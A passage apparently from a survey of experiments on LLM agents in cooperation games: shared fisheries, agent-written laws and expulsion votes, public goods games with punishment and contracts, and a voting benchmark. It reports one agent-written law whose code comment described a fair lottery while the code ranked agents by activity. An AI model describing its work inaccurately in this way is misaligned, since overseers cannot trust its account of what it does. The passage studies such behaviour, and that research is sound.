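$$\frac{10}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; 60,$$

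which holds when $\delta$ is at least 0.83. This is much more demanding than the 0.39 needed to hold prices high in the two-seller market, because a cheat here can walk away with six months' income.

The threat is believable, since an agent that expects the others to empty the lake has no reason to leave anything in it. For the same reason, emptying the lake in the first month remains an equilibrium whatever $\delta$ is. Agents in GovSim are prompted to optimise their income over "many months", with no last month specified, so both survival and collapse can be equilibrium outcomes. Neither a surviving lake nor an empty one therefore shows that the agents played an equilibrium.

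### The first results

Piatti and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024 in the fishery and in two other scenarios with the same arithmetic, one where shepherds share a pasture and one where factory owners pollute a river. In each run, five copies of the same model played together, and each model had five runs per scenario. The table lists every model that kept a resource from collapsing for 12 months in at least one run.

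| Model | Fishery: runs survived | Pasture: runs survived | River: runs survived | Average catch per agent in the fishery (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 71 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 56 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 109 |
| Qwen-110B | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 49 |
| GPT-4 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 33 |

GPT-4o had the highest overall survival rate, at 53 per cent. The smaller models, including GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and all the Llama models, never survived, and most used up the resource in the first month.

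Results varied widely with the story, even though the numbers were the same. Claude 3 Opus did best in the pasture, but its river runs all collapsed in the first month. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier than the pasture because agents track only fish, rather than both sheep and grass. Small samples may explain some of the variation. If the runs are independent, even five survivals out of five are compatible with a true survival rate of about one half.

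GPT-4o's fishery runs also show why survival is a poor measure of rational play. Its five agents together caught about 30 tons a month when the lake could have yielded 50. Any one of them could have taken 20 tons more every month without reducing the next month's stock. Unless an agent expected the others to retaliate, holding back was a mistake even from a selfish point of view, and the group earned 40 per cent less than it could have.

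Many of the collapses also look more like miscalculation than greed. When the researchers asked models to choose a catch in isolation, none picked a sustainable amount more than 30 per cent of the time. Models that did better on this task, or on calculating the sustainable catch, survived longer in the simulation. This is only a correlation, and stronger models tend to be better at many things.

### Talk, hints and newcomers

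In the four models with overall survival rates above 10 per cent, agents overused the resource by 22 per cent more when they couldn't talk. This is compatible with theory, even though the discussion isn't binding, because when a game has many equilibria, players can use conversation to settle on one. In most of GovSim's conversations, the agents agreed on a catch at or below the sustainable level. But the first catch comes before the first discussion, so a group that empties the lake in the first month has no chance to agree on a limit.

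Piatti and colleagues also tried a prompt based on "universalization", the moral test of asking what would happen if everybody acted the same way. They added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that if everyone fished more than a given number of tons, the stock would shrink the next month. Average survival time rose by four months across models and scenarios. In the fishery, the number of surviving runs with Claude 3 Haiku rose from zero to five out of five.

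However, the sentence also states the sustainable catch, so the improvement may come from that information instead of the moral idea. GPT-4o's results suggest this. It survived every fishery run even without the sentence, but with it the average catch per agent rose from 71 tons to 117. The number told overcautious agents how much they could safely take, which an appeal to restraint alone wouldn't do. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could ask "what if everybody did that?" without supplying the number. Some models failed even with the number. Llama-3-70B, for example, still used up the pasture in the first month of every run.

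In another test, a fifth agent joined four established GPT-4o agents after three months. Its instructions said it wanted to make money and didn't care whether any fish were left. GPT-4o's survival rate over the three scenarios fell from 53 to 33 per cent, but the fishery survived in all five runs. If the other four were catching 10 tons each, the newcomer could have taken the remaining 60 and ended the game. It evidently didn't, so it wasn't acting fully on its instructions. In one run that Piatti and colleagues describe, it began with large catches and reduced them after the others objected.

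### Repeating the experiment

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishery experiment with eight of the original models and three runs for each setting. As in the original study, the fishery survived every run with GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o but collapsed within two months with GPT-3.5, Mistral-7B and the Llama models. The hint helped again, and with it Llama-3-8B sustained the fishery in all three runs.

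Two models new to the test complicate the claim that only the largest models cooperate. DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, kept the fishery alive in every run and caught almost the full 120 tons per agent, so closed models aren't the only ones that can sustain it. With GPT-4o-mini, a small model, the fishery collapsed in the first month of every run. Each agent got exactly 20 tons, so they seem to have divided all the fish equally and left none to breed. With the hint, each agent caught the full 120 tons.

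Curvo and colleagues then mixed these two models in groups of five. With one GPT-4o-mini agent and four DeepSeek-V3 agents, all three runs survived. With two GPT-4o-mini agents, one run of three survived, and with three or four, none did. A single heavy fisher was tolerable partly because the lake can regrow. If four agents catch 10 tons each and one catches 20, the lake falls to 40 tons and regrows to 80, and a total catch of 30 tons the next month lets it recover completely. Discussion also helped, since GPT-4o-mini agents cut their catches after DeepSeek-V3 agents proposed a limit. But groups of four GPT-4-turbo agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent lasted less than four months on average, so a majority of capable agents doesn't guarantee survival.

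Curvo and colleagues also tested an inverted version of the fishery with the same mathematical structure. Trash piles up in a shared house, and the agents must spend effort removing it before the house becomes unlivable. Of eleven models that played both versions, eight survived every run in the house, compared with three at the lake. In the house, the agents sometimes discussed taking turns, which they never did as fishers. The researchers suggest that loss aversion, the tendency to work harder to avoid a loss than to make a gain, explains the difference. Chores may also be a more familiar problem, with rotas as a well-known solution in the training data.

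Describing how agents feel about each other can also change the catch. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) added statements to the prompts about whether agents liked, trusted or listened to one another. They ran GovSim with four models and scored each group mainly on survival and overuse. In groups of three, entirely positive relations gave clearly better scores than entirely negative ones in 10 of 12 comparisons. Compared with prompts that didn't mention relations, the effect of positive relations varied by model. In groups of five, GPT-4.1's scores hardly changed, Llama-3.3-70B's often improved, and those of GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen-3-32B sometimes got worse. Designers can therefore expect hostile roles to increase overfishing, but friendly roles may not prevent it.

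### Letting agents write the laws

In the original GovSim, agents can only make promises. They cannot enforce a catch limit or use paid punishment, in which an agent gives up some of its own income to reduce another's. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let agents make binding laws in a version called GovSim-SelfGovern.

After each round of fishing, the agents discuss what to do, and each may propose a law written as a short Python program. A law can set catch limits and penalties, move savings between agents and a common treasury, or expel a member. Before the vote, the simulation runs each proposal on a copy of the current state. If a proposal breaks the rules, for example by creating fish from nothing, its author gets an error message and up to two chances to repair it. Voters see a one-sentence summary of each valid law and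 a list of its immediate effects. Laws that win a majority run automatically in every later round.

Rehm also added a need to eat. Each agent needs 7 tons per round and starves, leaving the game permanently, if its catch and savings don't cover this. Five agents therefore need 35 tons, and the three versions of the lake differ in whether it can provide that much:

- In the abundant lake, capacity stays at 100 and the sustainable catch is 50.
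- In the strained lake, capacity falls to 65 and the sustainable catch to 32.5. All five can live only if they save enough from the early rounds.
- In the fatal lake, capacity falls to 56 and the sustainable catch to 28, which is enough for four.

Eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and Mistral played each version five times with lawmaking and five times without. The main measure is "intact" survival, which means completing all 12 rounds without anyone starving. The name is a little misleading, because expelled members don't count as starved. A run in which the group expels four agents and one survives is still intact.

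| Lake | Condition | Intact survival (%) | Average number of agents left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundant | No laws | 52.5 | 3.12 |
| Abundant | Laws by majority vote | 75.0 | 3.98 |
| Strained | No laws | 5.0 | 0.53 |
| Strained | Laws by majority vote | 5.0 | 0.62 |
| Fatal | No laws | 0.0 | 0.45 |
| Fatal | Laws by majority vote | 2.5 | 0.45 |
| Fatal | Laws by majority vote, with extended reasoning | 27.5 | 0.82 |
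| Fatal | Laws by one agent's decision | 15.0 | 0.47 |
| Fatal | Laws by majority vote, with a stocked treasury | 27.5 | 1.40 |

The improvement in the abundant lake is promising but not firmly established, with a p-value of 0.035 before correction and 0.211 after correcting for the six comparisons between groups with and without laws. Claude Haiku 4.5 accounted for four of the nine additional intact runs, going from none out of five to four. Mistral Small 4 fell from three intact runs without laws to one with them.

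Lawmaking barely helped under scarcity. In the strained lake, the same number of runs were intact with and without laws. In the fatal lake, one run out of 40 was intact with laws and none without.

### Why the laws failed under scarcity

Once the fatal lake has shrunk, a group without reserves can avoid starvation only by expelling someone. Agents often proposed expulsion but rarely passed it. Under majority vote, they proposed 2,171 valid laws across the three lakes. Catch limits made up 47 per cent of these and passed 35 per cent of the time. Laws whose listed effects named someone to expel made up 17 per cent and passed 1.6 per cent of the time.

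Self-interest explains why agents opposed laws that would expel them, but not why the other agents opposed those laws too. In the fatal lake, the agents a law would expel voted for it 6 per cent of the time. The agents it would spare voted for it only 18 per cent of the time, even though having fewer members improved their own chances. If everyone had voted selfishly, laws to expel one or two members would have passed easily. The spared agents' reluctance, which may reflect decency or a fear of being expelled next, led to starvation in this lake.

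Some of the no votes may also have been sound. Of the 118 laws in the fatal lake that named victims, 91 would have expelled at least two agents, often including the law's author. A lake kept at its capacity of 56 can feed four agents, so expelling one is enough unless the agents have already overfished. Only one of the 91 passed. A Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent wrote it, and it expelled four of the five members, three of whom voted for it. A comment in the code described a fair lottery, but the program ranked agents by how long they had been active. The run in which this law passed was the only intact one in the fatal lake under ordinary majority voting.

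Rehm concludes that the vote is the bottleneck. One test of this is to let a single agent enact laws without a vote. All 32 expulsion laws proposed this way took effect, but only 15 per cent of runs were intact, and the improvement over majority voting was not statistically significant. Qwen 3.5 122B had four of the six intact runs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the other two. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano proposed no expulsions in the fatal lake, with or without a vote, so these two models failed before the voting stage. The only voting rule the study tried was a simple majority, and a stricter rule such as unanimity would presumably have blocked even more laws.

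### What the ballot shows

A law can also expel members later, if a condition is met. When the condition hasn't been met yet, the list of immediate effects omits the expulsion. Such laws passed more often, so Rehm tested the difference in a controlled replay outside the game.

The replay used a law that Mistral Small 4 had written. When the stock falls to a set level, the law limits everyone's catch and expels any agent whose last catch and savings don't cover its needs. Rehm tested two levels. The first was above the current stock, so the expulsion would happen at once and the ballot named the victim. The second was 10 tons, so the expulsion would come later and the ballot listed no effects. The eight models approved the first version 8 per cent of the time and the second 55 per cent. Claude Haiku 4.5 cast 0 yes votes out of 60 for the first and 60 out of 60 for the second, while GPT-5.4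 Nano rejected both versions nearly every time.

The voters had noticed the expulsion. The ballot summary mentioned it, and two thirds of the voters who saw the summary cited it when explaining their votes. When Rehm replaced the summary with the full code, the share rose to 80 per cent. Approval fell for both versions of the law, but the deferred version still passed far more often, 35 per cent of the time against 4 per cent for the other.

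A follow-up separated the timing of the expulsion from the naming of the victim. The table shows the percentage of yes votes.

| Expulsion | Victim named? | When the voter is the victim | When another agent is the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | No | 14.0 | 16.0 |
| Immediate | Yes | 3.8 | 14.8 |
| Deferred | No | 53.8 | 56.1 |
| Deferred | Yes | 15.3 | 50.6 |

Timing had a larger effect than naming the victim. Naming mattered mainly when the voter was the one at risk, although a careful reader could always have identified the victim from the catches and savings on the ballot.

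The contrast between 8 and 55 per cent, which Rehm presents as an effect of how the choice is put to voters, is between two laws that differ in substance. One expels an agent today, while the other does so only if the stock falls to 10 tons, which may never happen. In the live games, 28 of the 31 enacted laws that named a victim came from runs that expelled someone in that round or later, compared with 24 of the 66 that deferred the expulsion. A voter who thinks the lake will recover has a good reason to prefer the deferred law. The effect of naming the voter is better evidence that presentation matters, because it is measured with the law and its timing unchanged.

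The 8 per cent figure also applies to only one law. In a separate set of 5,760 votes, the ballot proposed only to remove one named agent and explained how many agents the lake could feed. With no other text added, agents voted to remove another agent half the time, averaged over the three lakes and over runs with and without extended reasoning. They voted for their own removal 4 per cent of the time in the abundant lake and 34 per cent in the fatal lake.

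In the fatal lake, a short note on this ballot about duty to the community raised agents' acceptance of their own removal to 91 per cent, and one about putting oneself first lowered it to 2.5 per cent. Besides expressing a value, the first note endorsed removal and promised that sacrifice would be rewarded, so Rehm treats its effect as an upper bound.

Another note said that the group could expel a member only after a documented violation and a warning. It reduced votes to remove another agent by 28 percentage points, compared with 10 points for a note saying that the expelled agent would not survive. The proposed law met none of the stated conditions, so an agent that simply followed the rules would vote against it. The larger reduction therefore need not mean that agents care more about procedure than about death.

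### Extended reasoning and a treasury

Two changes raised intact survival in the fatal lake from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent, but they led to very different communities.

With extended reasoning, agents expelled members in all 11 intact runs, and the pass rate for expulsion laws rose from 3 to 30 per cent. Voters also became more willing to pass other laws, with approval of catch limits rising from 33 to 87 per cent. GPT-5.4 Nano proposed no expulsion laws without reasoning, but with it accounted for 29 of the 47 that passed. In the runs where any agents reached the end, about two remained on average, although the lake could have fed four. Reasoning didn't help every model. Qwen 3.5 Flash's runs shortened from an average of 10.4 rounds to 2.8.

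The treasury worked by making expulsion unnecessary. It started with 100 tons, which the agents could distribute only by passing a law. Once the lake has shrunk, five agents are together 7 tons short each round, so 100 tons covers the gap for 14 rounds. Ten of the 11 intact runs kept all five members, and expulsion proposals fell to about a third of their previous number. But the agents still had to pass a suitable law and avoid overfishing in the meantime. Qwen 3.5 Flash did so in all five runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mistral Large 3 in three each, and the other five models in none.

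## Public goods with punishment and other mechanisms for cooperation

Players in a public goods game pay for a shared resource instead of taking from one, as fishers do. Each participant still does best by leaving the sacrifice to others. Some models from 2024 contribute generously, but newer ones tend to free-ride unless a rule or an instruction gives them a reason to contribute.

### What a contributed token costs and returns

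Take the common pot that the organiser multiplies by 1.6 and divides equally, but with seven players who have 20 tokens each. A player who contributes $c_i$ tokens ends up with

$$\pi_i = 20 - c_i + \frac{1.6}{7}\sum_{j=1}^{7} c_j.$$

Players get back only 0.23 of each token they contribute and lose the other 0.77, whatever the others do. Contributing nothing is therefore dominant again, and in a single round it is the only equilibrium. Everyone then keeps 20 tokens, instead of the 32 each would have if all contributed everything. A player who contributed nothing while the other six contributed everything would get 47.

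Punishment can change this calculation. Suppose that after seeing the contributions, any player can pay one token to take three from someone else. A player who contributes nothing instead of 20 saves 15.4 tokens. If the other six each spend one token on punishment, the free-rider loses 18, so a player who expects this does better to contribute. If the threat deters free-riding, nobody has to spend tokens on punishment.

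But selfish players may not punish. Punishment comes after the contributions, so it can't increase them in that round, and the punisher loses a token. With a known last round, backward induction therefore rules out punishment and contributions in every round. If the game has no known end, punishing can benefit the punisher, because a free-rider who starts contributing 20 tokens per round earns each of the others 4.6 tokens per round. Even then, each player would prefer someone else to pay for the punishment. Economists call leaving this cost to others second-order free-riding, and even players who contribute fully to the project may do it.

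### Seven agents and two groups

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests how LLM agents handle both problems. It adapts a 2006 experiment in which Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach let people choose between a group with sanctions and one without.

Seven agents played 15 rounds. At the start of each round, every agent picked a group, received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute to that group's project. Members of the group with sanctions could then spend up to 20 more tokens to reward or punish other members. Each token spent on reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took away three. The agents couldn't talk, and their names changed every round. The prompts described the rules and the history but set no goal, so an agent that contributed was not disobeying an instruction to maximise its own payoff.

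The paper describes the second 20 tokens as an allowance only for the group with sanctions, but the reported payoffs are only possible if both groups received it. Each agent therefore earns 40 tokens per round if nobody contributes and 52 if everyone contributes everything, provided nobody punishes. In the table, an agent is a free-rider in any round where it contributed five tokens or fewer.

| Players | Average contribution | Average payoff per round | Choosing the group with sanctions (%) | Free-riders (%) | Punishments per reward |
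|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (2006) | 18.3 | – | 92.9 | – | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 46.8 | 99.6 | 0 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 41.4 | 58.9 | 0 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 45.7 | 98.5 | 0 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 48.1 | 97.5 | 0 | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 37.0 | 70.5 | 29.5 | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 41.5 | 100.0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 43.7 | 42.9 | 7.2 | 0.22 |
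| o1-preview | 9.2 | 43.5 | 47.6 | 51.4 | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 39.8 | 28.0 | 69.3 | 0.60 |

All four models without extended reasoning contributed more than any reasoning model. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also found four patterns in contributions over time. The non-reasoning models built up high contributions and kept them there. With o1-mini, contributions fell to zero and agents left the sanctioning group. At its low and medium settings, o3-mini kept contributing about 10 tokens. At its high setting, it swung between cooperation and defection, as did o1-preview, but these two were each run only once, while the others were run five times.

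The paper's title presents reasoning as the cause, but the evidence for that is mixed. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, and they differ from the other models in more ways than how long they reason. In the o3-mini comparison, where only the reasoning setting changed, the average contribution rose with more reasoning, although the high setting also had the most free-riders.

The agents' written explanations fit their behaviour. In GPT-4o's classification, cooperative arguments were 63 percentage points more common among agents that grew more cooperative than among agents that increasingly defected. The defecting agents more often cited equilibrium play or the gain from free-riding. When the researchers changed the game's parameters and presented the rules as a story, Llama-3.3-70B still cooperated and o1-mini still defected.

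### Reward instead of punishment

People punished more often than they rewarded, while every model did the opposite. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues question whether the models understand deterrence at all. For rewards to make contributing worthwhile in this game, a full contributor would have to receive 15.4 tokens more in rewards than a free-rider every round. Six tokens of punishment have the same effect and are needed only when someone free-rides.

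Rewards do have one advantage over punishment, since they only move tokens between agents, while each token spent on punishment destroys four, one from the punisher and three from the target. Without punishment, the average payoff would be 40 plus 0.6 times the average contribution. GPT-4o earned almost exactly that. Llama-3.3-70B contributed five tokens more than GPT-4o but earned less because its agents sometimes punished. Agents running o3-mini at its high setting would have earned more if nobody had contributed or punished. Contributions alone are therefore a poor measure of how well a group did.

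The comparison with people is uneven because the human share choosing the group with sanctions comes from the final rounds, while the models' figures are averages over all 15 rounds. By the final rounds, many people had moved there from the other group. The agents also picked their own groups, so the results can't show whether sanctions made them contribute or whether cooperative agents preferred the group with sanctions.

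Agents can also punish free-riders by refusing to deal with them. In 2025, Fu and colleagues built RepuNet, a system that tracks reputations and lets agents cut ties with defectors. It raised the cooperation rate in public goods games from 0.19 to 0.85, according to *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026). Second-order free-riding may be less of a problem with this kind of sanction, since an agent usually benefits from dropping a bad partner.

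### Do newer models still free-ride?

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, Qwen3-30B and the older GPT-4o. In its public goods game, three players each choose whether to contribute. Each gets 1.5 points if all contribute and 1 if nobody does, while a lone free-rider gets 2. The newer models free-rode almost every time, and GPT-4o about 80 per cent of the time. Models without reasoning free-rode too, so the difference that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found between reasoning and other models largely disappears here. But the prompts told every agent to maximise its own points, so free-riding was the correct response to the instruction.

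Some newer models defect without that instruction too. Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, included a condition in which the prompt asked for neither selfish nor generous play. They used the choices in prisoner's dilemmas and similar games to estimate how much weight $\lambda$ each model puts on the group's total payoff $W$, if it maximises

$$V_i = u_i + \lambda W,$$

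where $u_i$ is its own payoff. In the seven-player public goods game above, a contributed token costs its owner 0.77 and raises the group's total by 0.6, so an agent should contribute if $\lambda$ is at least 1.29. The estimate for GPT-4o was about 4.1. It was 0.11 for GPT-5.4 and zero for GPT-5.4 mini, Gemma 4 31B and Grok 4.1 Fast.

However, the weight depends on a model's instructions. GPT-4o mostly free-rode in the public goods game when Tewolde and colleagues told it to maximise its own points. The way a game is presented also affects play. The prisoner's dilemmas in *GT-HarmBench* are stories about AI risks, such as an arms race in autonomous weapons. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 reached the best joint outcome in 98 per cent of these games, while two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast reached it in 2 per cent. When the stories were removed and only the payoffs remained, models chose the equilibrium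 action 91 per cent of the time on average.

Cooperation also does not show that a model cares about the other players, since the model may expect to gain from cooperating. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) proposes separating the two motives by changing incentives and information until each motive predicts a different choice. The paper notes that this is currently difficult because nobody knows what would count as an incentive for a model. The newest models in these experiments are from the first half of 2026, so later ones may behave differently.

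### Four rules compared

Tewolde and colleagues then added rules that could make cooperation worthwhile even for a selfish agent:

- **Repetition:** the same players meet again with a probability of 80 per cent after each round, and see what happened in the last three rounds.
- **Reputation:** players meet new partners each round and see those partners' past actions. In a fuller version they also see how the partners' earlier partners had behaved.
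- **Mediation:** players may hand their decision to a mediator whose plan is public. The plan might be to contribute for everyone if all three players delegate, and otherwise to free-ride for those who did.
- **Contracts:** players agree on payments to each other that depend on their actions.

A simple contract can make contributing the dominant strategy in the three-player game. Free-riding gains a player 0.5 points whatever the others do, so it stops being worthwhile if each free-rider has to give 0.3 points to each of the other two players, a total of 0.6. The agents had to write the contracts and mediation plans themselves and vote on which to use.

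The table shows how far each rule moved average payoffs on a scale from universal defection (0) to full cooperation (100). The first column covers the public goods game, the prisoner's dilemma, a price-undercutting game and a game about trusting a partner with an investment.

| Rule | All four games | Public goods | Public goods after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Reputation, fuller history | 23 | 10 | – |
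| Reputation, partners' own actions | 32 | 17 | – |
| Repetition | 59 | 33 | 99 |
| Mediation | 70 | 47 | 100 |
| Contracts | 80 | 88 | 100 |

Cooperation can be an equilibrium under each of these rules, and universal defection always remains one, so theory did not predict the ranking. The ranking is somewhat uncertain, because rules next to each other in it differ little compared with the variation between games. In the trust game, for example, repetition did better than mediation or contracts.

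Contracts probably did so well in the public goods game because they leave an agent little to work out. In 94 per cent of cases, the contracts that agents proposed for this game made contributing at least as good as free-riding, whatever the others did. When the game is repeated, an agent can respond to a free-rider only by withholding its own contribution, which also hurts the third player.

Reputation has a problem related to second-order free-riding. Suppose Ann refuses to contribute because her partner is a known free-rider. An observer who sees only the refusal can't tell whether Ann was punishing a free-rider or is one herself. Fuller histories should help the observer tell the difference, but the agents cooperated less when they had them. They also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with those who had no history, which is the opposite of what a reputation system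 needs.

The last column of the table comes from a calculation in which models that earn more gradually replace those that earn less, without any agent learning. Without a rule, this selection removes the more cooperative models. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it favours models that use the rule well, and cooperation becomes almost universal.

Contracts also allow new mistakes because they move money between players. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged about 0.85 points, less than it would have earned if nobody had contributed. Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78. These averages are imprecise, but Tewolde and colleagues observe that Claude was sometimes too generous under contracts.

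### Describing a rule and enforcing it

*GT-HarmBench* tested mechanisms that existed only as text. To each of 1,535 scenarios, it added a paragraph describing one of five mechanisms: an exchange of non-binding messages, a binding commitment, a mediator who recommends actions, penalties for breaking an agreement, or payments between the players. Without these additions, the six models in this test reached the best joint outcome 62 per cent of the time. The average gain for each model ranged from 4 percentage points for GPT-5 Mini to 31 for DeepSeek V3.2. The mediator helped most (31 points) and the binding commitment least (3 points).

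These gains show how models respond to the *description* of a rule, but not whether they would keep following the rule after testing it. If an agreement is described but not enforced, an agent can break it and discover that it loses no money, but the experiment gave agents no chance to find this out. One of its four wordings also had a heavy moral tone, which can influence a model without changing its view of the incentives.

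The mediator in *GT-HarmBench* only gives advice. As Tewolde and colleagues point out, advice leaves defection dominant in a prisoner's dilemma. A selfish agent would therefore ignore it. Tewolde and colleagues' own mediator acts for the players who delegate to it, which changes what a player can gain by defecting. Advice does help selfish players in some of the other *GT-HarmBench* games, where each player mainly wants to match the other's choice, so part of the 31-point gain may be consistent with self-interest.

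A description can also make outcomes worse. In Chicken, when the added text led a model to predict that the other side would give way, the model often stood firm, which is the best reply. Crashes rose from 6 per cent of games to 38 per cent with binding commitments and 26 per cent with messages.

Huang and colleagues compared enforced and unenforced contracts in a prisoner's dilemma where each player also chose between high and low effort. The agents negotiated a contract and voted on it. In one version a program turned the contract into code and enforced it, and in another the agents read in their prompt that nobody would enforce it. The table shows how often pairs reached the best joint outcome, as a percentage averaged over five models.

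| Instruction to the agents | No contract | Unenforced contract | Enforced contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise your own payoff | 0 | 10 | 39 |
| Neither instruction | 9 | 89 | 87 |
| Maximise the group's payoff | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Agents given neither instruction did as well with an unenforced contract as with an enforced one, but enforcement mattered for agents told to be selfish. A designer who tests a rule only on agents with no strong goal may therefore conclude that enforcement is unnecessary, which would be wrong if users tell their agents to put their own profits first.

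### What a contract cannot see

Even under enforced contracts, selfish agents reached the best joint outcome only 39 per cent of the time, because the contracts could not depend on effort. Huang and colleagues illustrate the problem with two firms whose agents build software together. A contract can depend on whether each agent contributed, but not on how hard it worked. Selfish agents chose to cooperate 82 per cent of the time under these contracts, but often with low effort. They trailed prosocial agents by 60 percentage points when effort was hidden. When the researchers removed the choice of effort, the gap fell to 16 points, a difference that chance could explain.

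They argue from this that, in general, incentives alone can't be enough. A contract has to apply the same rule to all the situations its terms can't distinguish. If the best action differs between those situations, the rule is wrong in some of them. Selfish agents won't correct for this, but agents that care about the group's total payoff will, because they don't need a reward to choose the best action.

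The formal theorem in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* is weaker than it sounds, because its conclusion follows almost immediately from its assumption. It assumes that under every available mechanism, there is a positive probability of a situation in which the best outcome is not an equilibrium for selfish agents, and concludes that selfish agents fall short of the best outcome on average. Its relevance depends on how often the assumption holds. Huang and colleagues accept that the assumption fails when a contract can cover everything relevant, as in a public goods game with visible contributions, or when unlimited payments can depend on the right outcome. They claim that no "realistic" mechanism can close the gap, though the abstract on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML has "common" in place of "realistic".

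The experiment is also an easy test for prosocial agents, because their prompt told them to maximise the group's payoff and the researchers then scored them on whether they did. The near-perfect results show that the models can find the best joint action and take it when instructed, but not that they would keep to such a goal when their users want something else. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* makes the related point that prosocial prompts and training help only if model providers and users choose to use them.

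Prosocial agents are also easy to exploit. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a single selfish agent can cause a collapse and come out ahead of the others. They suggest that agents could inspect each other's code for a prosocial setting before agreeing to work together. Persuasion may also offer some protection. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report that one aligned agent spread cooperation to untrained agents through conversation in a team version of the prisoner's dilemma.

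Some contracts fail because agents write them badly, so better rules could also close part of the gap. In a version of the GovSim fishery where the lake's growth was predictable, agents could have written an ideal contract, but they set catch limits so low that enforced contracts reduced the total catch. They renegotiated in only 12 per cent of the rounds in which the contract was clearly inefficient. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that incentives weaken as participants adapt, so institutions have to keep updating them.

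In a workshop poster, some of the same researchers (Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues, including Huang) argue that aligned individuals are not enough and that groups of agents also need well-designed institutions. This is compatible with the case for prosocial goals, because contracts work well for behaviour that can be observed, and prosocial goals matter most for behaviour that can't.

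## Voting, from tactical ballots to vetoes

Voting honestly is a dominant strategy when there are only two options, but with three or more, a voter can sometimes get a better result by voting for something other than their favourite. Researchers have designed a test of whether LLM agents recognise when to do this, but it has no results yet. The best evidence on strategic play comes from a small bargaining game that ends in a vote, in which the agents voted well but made poor proposals.

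### Why an honest ballot can backfire

Suppose five voters choose among A, B and C. Each votes for one option, and ties go to A. Two voters vote for A and two for B. The fifth ranks C first, B second and A third. If the fifth voter votes for C, A and B tie, so A wins. If the fifth voter votes for B, B wins. C can't win whatever the fifth voter does, so voting for B is the best choice.

The tactical vote isn't obviously harmful, because a majority, B's two supporters and the fifth voter, prefers B to A. But the count now shows no support for C, and the fifth voter had to know how the others would vote. If the other four had split evenly between B and C, the same vote for B would have made C, the fifth voter's first choice, lose.

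Gibbard in 1973 and Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that changing the voting rule can't remove this problem. Their theorem covers any rule that picks a single winner from the voters' rankings without using chance, as long as at least three options can win. The only such rule that is strategy-proof, meaning that no voter can ever gain by misreporting their ranking, is a dictatorship, which always picks the same voter's favourite. The theorem doesn't establish how often voters can gain by misreporting or how hard those opportunities are to find.

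Equilibrium also predicts little in elections. If five voters all choose A, no single voter can change the winner, so this is an equilibrium even if everyone prefers B. A more informative test is to fix the other ballots and check whether an agent finds the best reply to them.

### A benchmark without model results

*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) tests LLM agents in 600 elections. In each election, an agent is one of five voters choosing among three, four or five options. The prompt gives the agent its own ranking, the other four ballots, the voting rule and the tie-breaking order. A program called the oracle tries every ballot the agent could cast, at most 120, and records which ones elect an option the agent ranks above the winner under an honest ballot. Such a ballot exists in half of the elections.

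The elections use five voting rules. The last column of the table shows how often a ballot picked at random improves the result in elections where improvement is possible.

| Rule | What decides the winner | Success of random ballots (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Most first places | 26.9 |
| Borda | Most points, with none for last place and one more for each place above it | 12.8 |
| Approval | Most approvals, where voters may approve any number of options | 18.7 |
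| Instant runoff | Last option standing after repeatedly dropping the one with the fewest first places | 29.9 |
| Copeland | Most wins in head-to-head majority comparisons | 21.7 |

The benchmark counts a dishonest ballot as successful manipulation if it gets the agent a better winner, as failed if it gains nothing although another ballot would have, and as needless if no ballot could have helped. Without these categories, an agent that misreports at random could look strategic. Each model will vote in every election under four prompts. One tells it to follow its ranking, another to get the best winner it can, a third to remember that honest voting matters, and a fourth to act as an expert in voting theory.

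The paper reports calibration baselines but no results from language models. A voter who is always honest never succeeds and never manipulates needlessly. Random ballots succeed in 22 per cent of the elections where success is possible, and count as needless manipulation in 93 per cent of the others. Nobody appears to have published results from language models since, so we still don't know how often LLM agents would vote tactically in these elections.

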